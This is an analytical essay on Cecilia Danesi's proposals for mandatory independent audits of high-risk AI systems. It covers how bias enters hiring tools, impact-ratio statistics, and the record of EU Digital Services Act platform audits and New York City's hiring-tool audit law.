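# Cecilia Danesi's proposals for algorithmic audits and impact assessments

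## What Danesi proposes and why

Cecilia Celeste Danesi, an Argentine lawyer, proposes that the law require high-risk AI systems to be audited by independent teams drawn from several disciplines. High-risk systems are those whose errors or biases can seriously harm people's lives or rights. She also wants institutions and essential services to tell the public where they use AI.

Danesi co-directs the master's programme in the ethical governance of AI at the Pontifical University of Salamanca (UPSA). The programme's brochure, *Gobernanza ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), also lists her as a consultant to the European Commission and to ParlAmericas, which brings together the 35 national legislatures of the Americas, and as a member of Women4EthicalAI, a UNESCO platform that works to bring women into the design and regulation of AI. ParlAmericas' *Intercambio parlamentario virtual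 sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales* (2023) describes the online meeting in June 2023 where the organisation presented its Bancada Digital, a group of legislators who develop bills on digital governance. Danesi was a panellist at that meeting and now advises the group.

Danesi trained as a specialist in the law of damages. *Derechos digitales y auditorías algorítmicas*, the guide to her UPSA course on digital rights and audits, lists her as a researcher and lecturer in civil obligations, damages, and AI and law at the University of Buenos Aires, where she is also deputy director of the postgraduate programme in AI and law. Her book *Struggling against algorithmic bias* (2022) covers civil liability and other legal remedies, and a 2024 book covers the reform of EU product liability. She wrote *El imperio de los algoritmos* ("The Empire of Algorithms", 2022) for general readers.

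Danesi has written little on audits themselves, mostly in passages of a paragraph or two. The main policy text is *Auditing algorithms as a way to prevent algorithmic bias*, a 2024 brief that she and Mario Torres Jarrín wrote for T20 Brasil, that year's edition of the think-tank group that advises the G20.

### Audit, impact assessment and transparency duty

Danesi's proposals draw on three legal instruments that are easy to confuse. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter.

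The chain normally carries out an *algorithmic impact assessment* before anyone uses the tool, recording whom the scores might harm (such as women returning from years of childcare or people with foreign diplomas), how badly, and what it will do about the harm. An *algorithmic audit* examines the tool, its data and its effects on applicants against stated criteria. If the software passes 20 of every 100 men and 12 of every 100 women, the auditors look for the cause, report it and set out corrections. A *transparency duty* legally requires the chain to disclose that software scores the applications, what the scores are for and how the software arrives at them.

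None of these measures can replace the others. An applicant who knows that software rejected her still cannot tell whether it treats women worse than men, because she would need to see everyone else's results. Even a careful assessment on paper is a forecast, and the tool may behave differently once it processes real applications.

Argentine legislators use the term "algorithmic impact assessment" in roughly this sense. Article 12 of a bill in the Cámara de Diputados (2026) would require public bodies to identify the risks, possible biases, measures against them and means of supervision before introducing any AI system that may affect rights. Another bill in the same chamber, the *Ley de Evaluación de Impacto Algorítmico*, would extend such a duty to private companies.

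Danesi herself uses the terms more loosely. In her chapter of *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), published by the Latin American and Caribbean Economic System (SELA), she recommends UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, which evaluates a system's risks before and after launch. An assessment that continues after launch partly overlaps with an audit. Her course guide presents audits and impact assessments together as new legal devices for protecting human dignity, but neither text defines where one ends and the other begins, so anyone drafting a law from her texts would have to define that boundary themselves.

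### How bias gets in

Danesi and Torres Jarrín write in the T20 brief that the term "algorithmic bias" sums up the main danger of AI. They mean that people's prejudices pass into AI systems, which amplify them and entrench social gaps.

Danesi summarises how this happens with the formula "P.E.A.", from the Spanish words for programmer, training and learning (*programador, entrenamiento, aprendizaje*). The formula comes from *El imperio de los algoritmos*, and she returns to it in her doctoral thesis. The hiring tool can illustrate all three routes. The first is through its programmers, who decide what a good candidate looks like. If they reward an unbroken career, they put many mothers at a disadvantage. The second is through the training data. In *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la 'algocracia'*, her November 2025 essay for the Spanish magazine Telos, Danesi gives the example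 of hiring algorithms that penalise women because the historical record favours male candidates. The third is through use. She writes in the same essay that every interaction with an AI system trains it, so it also learns its users' stereotypes. The hiring tool would learn in this way from recruiters who keep opening the men's applications.

This works well as a teaching device, with two reservations. First, the third route exists only in systems that keep updating from use. A model frozen at release doesn't learn more until somebody retrains it. Second, the formula has no letter for the buyer. A tool that works tolerably for hiring office staff in one country may go wrong when a chain uses it to hire warehouse workers in another, even if nobody has changed the code or the data. Danesi warns in the SELA chapter that Latin American countries risk importing technology from other regions without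 the capacity to judge its local effects, but she does not connect this problem to P.E.A.

As evidence of bias the brief's authors name several systems, without dates. The main cases are by now history:

- Google Photos labelled black people as gorillas, as a user discovered in June 2015.
- Amazon began building a recruiting tool in 2014 and later gave it up because it marked down women, as Reuters reported in October 2018.
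- Face-recognition software from the French company Idemia confused black women with one another far more often than white women in US government tests, on which Wired reported in July 2019.
- Bloomberg analysed more than 5,000 images from the image generator Stable Diffusion in June 2023 and found racial and gender stereotypes more extreme than the real disparities.

These cases show how bias came to light, but they don't measure how biased current systems are. The problems emerged through a user, a news agency, a government laboratory and a team of data journalists, and no legally required audit played a part. A defender of voluntary testing could fairly reply that Amazon's own staff found the fault in its recruiting tool. But the public learned of it from journalists, more than a year after the company had disbanded the team that built the tool.

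### Why nobody contests a system they cannot see

Bias matters more when the people it harms cannot object, and Danesi and Torres Jarrín think such people mostly cannot, because AI is everywhere yet imperceptible. In their T20 brief, they attribute this mainly to the law, which they say does not require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or to reveal how their algorithms work. That was already too strong as a general statement in 2024, and they themselves cite a New York City law that requires employers to tell candidates when they use AI in hiring. They write that once the law makes transparency and explainability mandatory, outsiders can evaluate algorithms for bias, unfavourable treatment of vulnerable groups and unrepresentative data.

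Danesi's thesis, *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho del Consumo*, makes the legal side of this argument clearer. It examines the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, under which an injured consumer has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That may be impossible when an AI system is opaque. Some of the opacity is technical, since even experts struggle to reconstruct how certain models reach a result. The rest is legal, which Danesi says happens either because the system's owner invokes intellectual property and trade secrecy, or because no rule requires transparency and so nobody asks for it.

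Danesi concludes that the law urgently needs to lighten the victim's burden of proof. Her proposal for audits may complement that change, because an auditor can look for harm that no victim has noticed, while a lawsuit requires a victim who knows that something has happened to her. Danesi does not make this link explicit in the brief or the essay, but it would explain why a specialist in damages came to argue for inspections.

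### Why principles are not enough

Danesi and Torres Jarrín complain that most countries stop at ethical principles, which "end up being a dead letter" without the force of law. They want what they call a coercive ethical framework. Danesi has kept to this position since. In the Telos essay she writes that declarations of good intentions are not enough and that binding rules must balance platforms' power against citizens' rights. In the SELA chapter she adds that ethics cannot be a marketing strategy.

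The thesis explains how voluntary disclosure can fail, which these shorter texts leave out. A company with something to hide can cite trade secrecy and decline to disclose, and the people affected never learn that there was anything to ask about. A principle of fairness then cannot be applied, because nobody outside the company can check whether the company respects it.

That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure but a weaker one for compulsory audits, which might also have little effect if the auditors are lenient or nobody acts on their findings. The brief does not compare a country that has only principles with one that has a binding duty. It instead cites some exceptions with approval, chiefly the EU's AI Act and the New York law, which also requires annual independent audits. Both were too recent in 2024 to have much of a record.

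Danesi still wants to use the principles. She and Torres Jarrín offer the OECD's principles on AI and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as guidelines for their proposed framework. In the SELA chapter, she praises the UNESCO text, which more than 190 countries have endorsed, because it comes with practical tools. The sensible reading is that she wants the law to require checks, using the principles to decide what to check for.

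### From seven recommendations to four commitments

The T20 brief contains seven recommendations to governments:

1. Create an interdisciplinary expert committee to advise the public sector and issue guides to good practice.
2. Draw up a strategic plan for AI with each government's priorities.
3. Establish mandatory supervision of high-risk algorithms, those that could do people great harm, for example by discriminating against them.
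4. Study which technologies are disruptive and what they do to societies, then call an international conference to agree a treaty on regulating them.
5. Set up a permanent dialogue between the G20 and the big technology companies, with a G20 "Tech Ambassador".
6. Encourage the T20 to carry out joint research on the effects of disruptive technologies.
7. Reform education at every level so that it covers these technologies.

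Only the third bears directly on particular AI systems, and it uses the word "supervision", which could mean anything from a register to a full inspection. The mandatory audit appears a page later, among the outcomes the authors hope for. They write that the G20 should recommend an initiative on ethical governance that "has to include a mandatory algorithmic audit for high-risk AI systems". Since the brief has auditing in its title, "supervision" can reasonably be read as meaning this audit, although the text contains little about audits and a good deal about diplomacy.

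The authors treat transparency as necessary for any evaluation, yet none of the seven recommendations makes it a duty.

Danesi and Torres Jarrín chose the G20 because the largest technology companies are mainly American and Chinese, so regional law such as the EU's does not reach far enough. But the G20 cannot legislate, and its recommendations bind nobody until member states turn them into law. Until then, the objection that Danesi and Torres Jarrín raise against ethical principles applies to these recommendations too. The treaty in the fourth recommendation might answer this objection, but it would take years, and the brief does not include a draft.

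In her Telos essay a year later, Danesi frames her proposals as a digital version of Rousseau's social contract, a collective agreement on the limits of AI and on who answers for it. She says it should include at least four commitments: mandatory audits for high-risk systems; public transparency about the use of AI in institutions and essential services; human responsibility, so that no important decision rests on an algorithm alone; and diversity, so that people of different genders, cultures and social backgrounds take part in design and supervision.

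Danesi now gives the audit more prominence and detail than it had in the brief. She compares it with the external reviews of companies' accounts. She wants independent and interdisciplinary teams able to detect bias, assess risks and propose corrections, and she sees their work as social and legal as well as technical. She wants them to evaluate the real impact of algorithms, above all in justice, health, security and public administration. In the brief, "interdisciplinary" described the advisory committee and government planning, and "independent" appeared only in the description of New York's law.

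Transparency is now a separate demand, but a narrower one than the 2024 brief's diagnosis called for. The brief criticized companies in general, while the 2025 commitment covers only institutions and essential services. A supermarket's hiring tool is hard to fit into either category, even though biased hiring is one of Danesi's own examples in the essay. The treaty, the ambassador and the G20 no longer appear.

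In the SELA chapter of July 2025, published between the two texts, she suggests giving the auditing to autonomous national agencies instead. These agencies would also issue opinions, accompany the introduction of systems and guarantee transparency. Companies should make ethical impact assessments and publish transparency reports. One practical obstacle she names is that many Latin American countries lack people trained in algorithmic auditing. Her course in Salamanca, which runs again from September 2026 to January 2027, lists algorithmic auditing among its learning outcomes and covers the design of supervisory agencies.

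### What a reviewer made of the book

*El imperio de los algoritmos* is the broadest of these works. Sáenz Leandro's review, *Datificación, gobernanza y poder algorítmico* (2024), published in the journal of the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs (CIDOB), describes it as an accessible introduction for non-specialists. He counts among its best features the P.E.A. formula and Danesi's insistence on explainable algorithms and on transparency wherever AI affects public life. He reports in general terms that she thinks not everything should be automated, especially where fundamental rights are at stake, and that algorithmic audits need to become increasingly standardised, with ethical checks at several stages of a system's development. The call for standardisation does not reappear in the brief or the essay, where Danesi names no standard for auditors to apply.

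The review is friendly, and Sáenz Leandro does not test the case for audits. He does identify two subjects that the book leaves for further work: how people, particularly in Latin America, resist these technologies or use them for their own purposes, and the role Latin American states play between big technology companies and citizens. He points out that governments keen to modernise can themselves extend corporate surveillance and algorithmic power at the expense of citizens' rights.

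This second point has become more pressing since Danesi wrote the book. A state that buys a system to allocate benefits or direct police patrols has reasons to avoid finding that the system is biased, and under the SELA proposal an agency of the same state would do the audit. As safeguards, Danesi says the agencies should work autonomously and with the participation of several groups in society. She does not discuss who would fund the agencies' work or appoint their heads.

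## Which systems to audit, when, and what to examine

### Harm or sector

A law that requires audits has to define which systems it covers, and Danesi has described them in two ways. The T20 Brasil brief's criterion is whether a system could do people "huge harm". In the Telos essay, Danesi does not define "high-risk" but wants audits especially in justice, health, security and public administration.

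The supermarket's hiring tool fits only one of the two descriptions. It meets the harm test, since a wrongly rejected applicant may lose a livelihood and the brief gives discrimination as an example of huge harm, but a supermarket belongs to none of the four sectors. Conversely, software that orders bed linen for a hospital is used in a critical sector but can hardly ruin anyone's life. The word "especially" suggests that Danesi means the sectors as priorities within a wider category, and only that reading makes the two texts consistent. A legislator who took the sectors as the full list would leave out private hiring, which the EU's AI Act counts among its high-risk uses. That gap would be large, since Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

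The harm test is the better rule, but it is hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a tool needs an audit before anyone knows whether it discriminates. The brief also doesn't specify how likely or serious the harm must be. One of its references, Aránguiz Villagrán's (2022) guide for the Inter-American Development Bank, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, offers a way to grade that harm. He rates a system's "criticality" by its importance (such as whether it assigns rights or benefits or feeds other systems) and its risk. Risk depends on how often the system errs, how much harm an error does, and whether errors fall more on some groups than others.

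For the hiring tool, the second of these is easy to judge in advance. The first and third are largely guesses until the tool has processed real applications, so a regulator would have to rely on how similar tools have performed. Aránguiz Villagrán also accepts that some systems are too inaccurate and too dangerous to introduce at all, so they would not reach the audit stage.

### Why disclosure comes first

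In the brief, Danesi and Torres Jarrín put disclosure before evaluation. They want to know how algorithms are used and "specially their objectives and variables". Disclosing the use tells an auditor that a system exists and whom it affects. The objective matters because a tool that predicts who will stay five years may favour different people from one that predicts sales. The variables suggest what to test, because a career gap or a postcode can stand in for sex or ethnic origin even if the tool never receives either.

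This kind of disclosure helps an auditor decide what to investigate but provides few answers. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications that the hiring-software company pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022. The software's variables came from online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. None of these variables refers openly to race, yet the software disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants for some positions.

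The brief also treats transparency and explainability as one precondition. Bustelo Gracia, in *Hacia una gobernanza algorítmica transparente* (2025), separates explainability, which helps users understand a decision, from auditability, which lets experts test the system. A clear and complete notice to applicants may still contain no data that an auditor could use for calculations. Danesi asks for public transparency, but neither the brief nor the essay includes a right for auditors to access data or models, so a law would have to add one.

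### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. She can send the hiring tool pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, such as a two-year gap, and see whether the score changes. But she can't tell from this how the tool treats the chain's actual applicants, who may be quite different from the invented ones. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that such auditors get a skewed estimate when their queries don't match the population the system serves.

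Even the form of the output affects how many cases auditors need. In one test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), they needed 191 on average when they saw only yes-or-no decisions, but 94 when they saw the scores behind them.

Data about real people solves some of these problems. Group totals alone can show discrimination. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, give the example of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which in 2021 examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances using only tables of the algorithm's past decisions and errors. The institute's analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But auditors cannot regroup totals. If the supermarket provides one table by sex and another by ethnic group, they cannot work out what happened to the women of one ethnic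 group.

Auditors can make that calculation if they have enough individual records that include the tool's decisions. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend. The model labelled Black people as future reoffenders more often than white people, by about seven percentage points. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, however, the model wrongly appeared to disadvantage white people, and in samples of 500 the share rose to 25%. A company that cooperates but hands over a small file could therefore appear fair by chance.

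If auditors get data but not the system's decisions, they have to build their own copy of the model. Testing the copy shows how such a model tends to behave, which is weaker evidence than the real system's decisions.

Access to the model itself (white-box access) lets auditors inspect its internal weights and retrain it, for example to see what happens without a suspect variable. It doesn't show them whether recruiters follow the scores, and it doesn't always explain an error. Aránguiz Villagrán notes that with some opaque models, a technical audit can only check whether the developers took the necessary precautions. He advises public bodies to settle access when they buy a system, with contract clauses that allow any number of audits and require the supplier to provide the source code and technical documentation. If a buyer waits until something goes wrong to ask for access, the supplier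 has good reason to refuse.

### From a list of faults to a procedure

Danesi and Torres Jarrín want evaluators to look for, among other things, biases, discrimination, unfavourable treatment of vulnerable or minority groups, and unrepresentative or unreliable data. The list includes both possible causes of harm, such as unrepresentative data, and harms themselves, such as unfavourable treatment. An auditor has to check for both because either can occur without the other.

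In the Telos essay, Danesi's social, legal and technical audit must also evaluate a system's real impact, which an impact assessment forecasts. The audit therefore takes over part of the assessment's work by checking whether the forecast was right. If the assessment predicted that women returning from childcare might lose out, the auditors count how many did and look for groups that the forecast overlooked.

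She gives no procedure for this. Aránguiz Villagrán does, in six stages adapted from a framework that Raji, Smart and colleagues published in 2020 for internal audits:

1. **Scope.** The auditors study what the product is meant to do, the principles behind its design and the record of similar systems, and they assess its social impact.
2. **Stakeholders.** They map the people involved, prepare questions and interview the teams.
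3. **Documents.** They draw up checklists, a profile of the data (its source, collection, structure and quality) and a profile of the model.
4. **Testing.** They review the documents, simulate faults, search for vulnerabilities and prepare a matrix of risks.
5. **Analysis.** They finalise the matrix, plan how to reduce the risks and write the report.
6. **Follow-up.** The organisation decides whether to keep the system, change it or stop using it, and then tracks the corrections.

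The guide's first stage includes a social impact assessment, so the two instruments overlap there as well as in Danesi's proposals. Auditors are also meant to define every affected group, including people who never use the system. For example, software that sets bus frequencies also affects the journeys of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The Inter-American Development Bank could draw on its 2021 audit of LAURA, a Brazilian AI system for health care, which it carried out with the firm Eticas Consulting.

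The guide is less helpful on measuring unequal treatment. Aránguiz Villagrán prefers verdicts of "compliant" or "non-compliant" wherever possible, because graded results create grey areas. That works for checking whether a company kept its records, but less well for bias, where the result is an estimate and a few more applicants could change the verdict.

More recent methods deal specifically with hiring. FINDHR, an EU-funded project, produced a framework for impact assessment and auditing, which CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation* describes as covering the phases before, during and after the system processes data. The project focuses particularly on intersectional discrimination, meaning discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. Bommasani and colleagues supply a calculation that any auditor with the right records can repeat.

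### A worked example

Suppose that 400 people apply to the supermarket chain, 100 in each of four groups. The tool passes 144 of them to a recruiter.

| Applicants | Selected out of 100 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men of group A | 36 | 0.90 |
| Men of group B | 40 | 1.00 |
| Women of group A | 40 | 1.00 |
| Women of group B | 28 | 0.70 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The selection rate is 38% for men and 34% for women, so the ratio for women is 0.89. The rates for groups A and B are also 38% and 34%, which gives group B the same ratio. The auditors find that women of group B have a ratio of 0.70 only when they combine the two characteristics.

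US regulators have long judged such figures by the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a disadvantage that may need justification. The rule refers to race, sex and ethnic group. An employer who checked sex and ethnic group separately would find an impact ratio of 0.89 for each and might conclude that there was no adverse impact. New York City's law on hiring tools also uses the impact ratio.

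A ratio of 0.70 is still not proof of discrimination. With 100 people in each group, a gap of this size can arise by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore require a second condition, a test statistic of at least 1.96, which they calculate as

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, and $p$ the selection rate of both groups together. For 40 and 28 out of 100, $p$ is 0.34 and $z$ is about 1.79, just short of the threshold. With 200 applicants in each group and the same rates, $z$ would be about 2.53 and the gap would count. The tool could be exactly as biased in both cases.

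Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the 4/5ths rule often signalled adverse impact even though the underlying groups did not differ. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that the rule ignores sampling error, which makes it practical to enforce but easy to trigger in small samples. Auditors who compare many groups and keep the worst result make false signals more likely, so they need to correct for the number of comparisons.

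A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact either, because the federal rule allows smaller differences to count when they are statistically and practically significant. Across all pymetrics applications, every racial group had a ratio above 0.8, but when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Auditors should therefore break the figures down by job as well as by combinations of characteristics, although each breakdown leaves fewer people to count.

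The rule's legal future in the United States is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the federal employment-discrimination agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the underlying guidelines for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency wrote in its summary that rescinding them would not affect how other agencies apply them. Any country can still use the arithmetic, but the 0.8 threshold is a convention that each legislature would have to adopt or replace.

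### What the legal and social parts add

The legal part of the audit examines whether the employer can justify the gap. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) explains that in US law, an employer whose test has a disparate impact must show that the test is objective and "consistent with business necessity". The ratio can't show this because it includes no information about the job. Suppose the tool marks down experience in domestic work, which women of group B list more often than other applicants. The chain would need evidence that such experience predicts poorer work in a shop. Such evidence may be hard to find. A roundtable report by the women's rights organisation WIDE+, *Recording available of online roundtable* (2025), describes the evidence that hiring tools pick the most suitable candidates as inconclusive.

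Lawyers must also establish whether local law recognises a combined category such as "women of group B", and whether the auditors may hold data on ethnic origin. CORDIS describes a tension in Europe between data protection and anti-discrimination rules on this point. Missing data can seriously affect an audit's results. About 62% of pymetrics applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the harm.

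The social part covers what happens before and after the tool makes its selection. FINDHR's researchers spoke to people from underrepresented groups in seven European countries. AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* (2022, last updated 2025) reports that some had changed the spelling of their names to sound "more Western", retouched their photographs or played down their experience to get past the software. A tool might therefore show an acceptable ratio partly because applicants are hiding who they are. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) recommends that the law require equality bodies, civil society and groups who experience discrimination to take part in evaluating these systems, which would be one way to find out whether this is happening.

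Some of a hiring system's real impact can't be found in any single employer's records. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would predict. Someone auditing the supermarket alone would find only one rejection. If Danesi's "real impact" includes this kind of exclusion, someone has to audit the supplier across its customers.

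### When to audit, and when to audit again

Danesi specifies little about timing. The impact assessment she recommends in the SELA chapter runs before and after launch, and auditors can measure real impact only once a system is in use, so at least one audit has to happen after launch. She doesn't say whether a high-risk system may be deployed before an independent examination, how soon the first audit must happen or what should trigger another. The brief mentions New York's annual audits approvingly but doesn't propose an interval.

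Aránguiz Villagrán recommends auditing a system after it has begun operating, ideally at the end of a pilot. Software that ranks families for social benefits, for example, should start in a small city before it reaches a whole region. He warns against auditing too early, when important parts are missing, or too late, when people have already suffered harm. He also advises against sporadic audits. He sets no fixed interval but wants the frequency to reflect the risk of error.

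The pymetrics case supports checking systems while they are in use. The company tried to remove bias from each model it built. Researchers whose study it funded inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Adverse impact still appeared in real applications, though possibly not from those seven models, so a check during development did not guarantee fair results for every position.

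One audit during use isn't enough either, because its findings hold only while the system behaves as it did when the auditors examined it. Retraining changes the model, and new applicants can change the results even when the model stays the same. Suppose the tool selects 40% of people with an unbroken career and 10% of those with a gap, and that no men have gaps. In a city where 20% of female applicants have a gap, the tool selects 34% of women, which is 0.85 times the rate for men. In another city, where 40% of female applicants have a gap, it selects 28% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.70. A correct audit in the first city therefore isn't reliable evidence about the second.

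A sensible law would therefore require a new audit after a system is retrained or moved to a different population, as well as at regular intervals. Systems that keep learning from their users, the third route in Danesi's P.E.A. formula, have no final version for auditors to approve. FINDHR's separate protocol for continuously monitoring recruitment systems in use is the better model for these.

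## Who should carry out the audits, and whether mandatory audits work

Danesi proposes that independent, interdisciplinary teams modelled on outside accountants carry out the audits, with people of diverse backgrounds taking part in supervision. In the Telos essay, she adds that citizens cannot trust high-risk systems without such audits. She doesn't specify in her texts who appoints and pays the team or what follows when a system fails. Lawmakers have had to answer those questions in two laws, one for the largest online platforms in the EU and one for employers in New York City.

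### The auditor, the adviser and the supervisor

In their 2024 brief, Danesi and Torres Jarrín mention an expert advisory committee, which comes from their first recommendation, and a supervisory agency. Both are public bodies separate from the auditors. They note that some countries are creating such agencies and give Spain's AESIA as an example. For the supermarket's hiring tool, the committee would publish advice on testing such tools, the auditors would test this one, and the agency would read the auditors' report and decide what the chain has to do about it.

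Danesi's SELA proposal would have national agencies do the auditing. This would end companies' influence over their auditors, but an agency would have to judge its own work whenever an applicant complained that an audit had missed something. The agencies would probably do better to leave most audits to others and repeat a sample of them.

### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
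|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit staff | Widest, including code and colleagues | Weakest, since the company controls their careers | Know the system, may lack legal or social expertise | Probably lowest, paid by the company |
| Outside firm under contract | Whatever the contract or the law grants | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm | Varies widely | A fee, usually paid by the company |
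| Public agency | As wide as its legal powers | Independent of the company, less so of the government | Has to recruit scarce specialists | Paid from public funds |
| Researchers, journalists, civil society | Often only what the public can see | Strongest | Often deep, on one kind of problem | Grants, donations and unpaid time |

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, instead distinguish auditors mainly by whether they have a contract with the audited company. They call those with a contract "internal", which puts the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act in the same class as the company's own staff. External auditors choose their own targets, but they struggle to get data and may face retaliation from the company when they publish. Danesi's independent teams could be internal or external, depending on who hires them.

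No kind of auditor is best in every respect, and publishing an audit's findings often changes little. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by regulators, journalists, law firms and others, and found that only some led to consequences such as a redesigned product or a new rule. A sensible law would combine hired auditors, who can see inside the system, with a right for outsiders to check those auditors' conclusions.

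### What the EU requires of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to be audited every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the safeguards. The audit firm must not have sold the platform other services in the preceding twelve months, its fee must not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditors access to its data, staff and premises.

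For each duty in the Act, the auditors conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is anything less than "positive", the platform has a month to report how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. A failed audit does not itself result in a fine, which only the European Commission can impose after making its own legal findings.

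The duty applies to services with about 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026. ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the additional obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

These audits check whether a platform fulfils the Act's duties, such as assessing the risks it creates for society and reporting how it moderates content. They are only indirect evidence about Danesi's proposal, because they don't examine individual systems for bias. But they test her idea of modelling algorithmic audits on accounting, since accounting firms carried out most of them.

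### What the platform audits found

The first reports, on nineteen services, came out in late 2024. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced seventeen of them. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts eighteen of the nineteen as "negative", but this includes qualified opinions, where the auditors may only have had comments. Zornetta reports that Pinterest, for example, met 61 requirements, partly met four and breached none. Booking.com met only 33 of 80, and its auditors could not reach a conclusion on another 30. Only Wikipedia met every requirement that applied to it.

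In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions. Yet Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, report that the share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. All three work for KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, and they read the change as better compliance. They may be right, but the positive, commented and negative shares add up to 100% in both years, so the figures exclude any duties on which auditors declined to give a conclusion.

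In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no conclusion on fourteen of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating them and might hold evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for this and points out that a second opinion would be most useful on these obligations. He also found that EY mostly copied the text of the law as its test of compliance and left Meta, Facebook's owner, to define the vague terms. His most serious finding for algorithmic audits is that EY's report on YouTube stated that it gave no form of assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

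One auditor, FTI Consulting, was tougher. In its audit of X, it ignored the industry's advice to stay silent during investigations and concluded, among other things, that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommendation system. FTI was not reliably strict, however. Zornetta notes that it cleared X on giving researchers access to public data, even though the Commission had already issued preliminary charges on that issue. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk assessment, and for the second round it hired a different firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system. One company's conduct can't settle that question, and only two of the nineteen services, X and AliExpress, changed auditors. Still, the rules allow a platform to replace a critical auditor after a single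 year.

The audits revealed some useful facts. The Facebook report, for instance, shows that the company counts 72 hours as "timely" when it handles complaints, a figure that regulators can now dispute. But finding such facts takes patience. The third round of reports was out by December 2026, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their magazine built an AI search tool to help people read them.

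### What happened in New York

The law that Danesi and Torres Jarrín cite as an example for others is closer to what she proposes, because it deals with bias in particular tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools" and took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

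In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find any of this information. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to catch anything missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

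The study can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the software's output decides the matter alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet that test. If the supermarket's recruiters gave the score the same weight as an interview, the chain could decide that it needed no audit, while a competitor with identical software would need one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Their sample also came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

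Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8. Employers may have published only favorable results. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case may cost far more than the fines.

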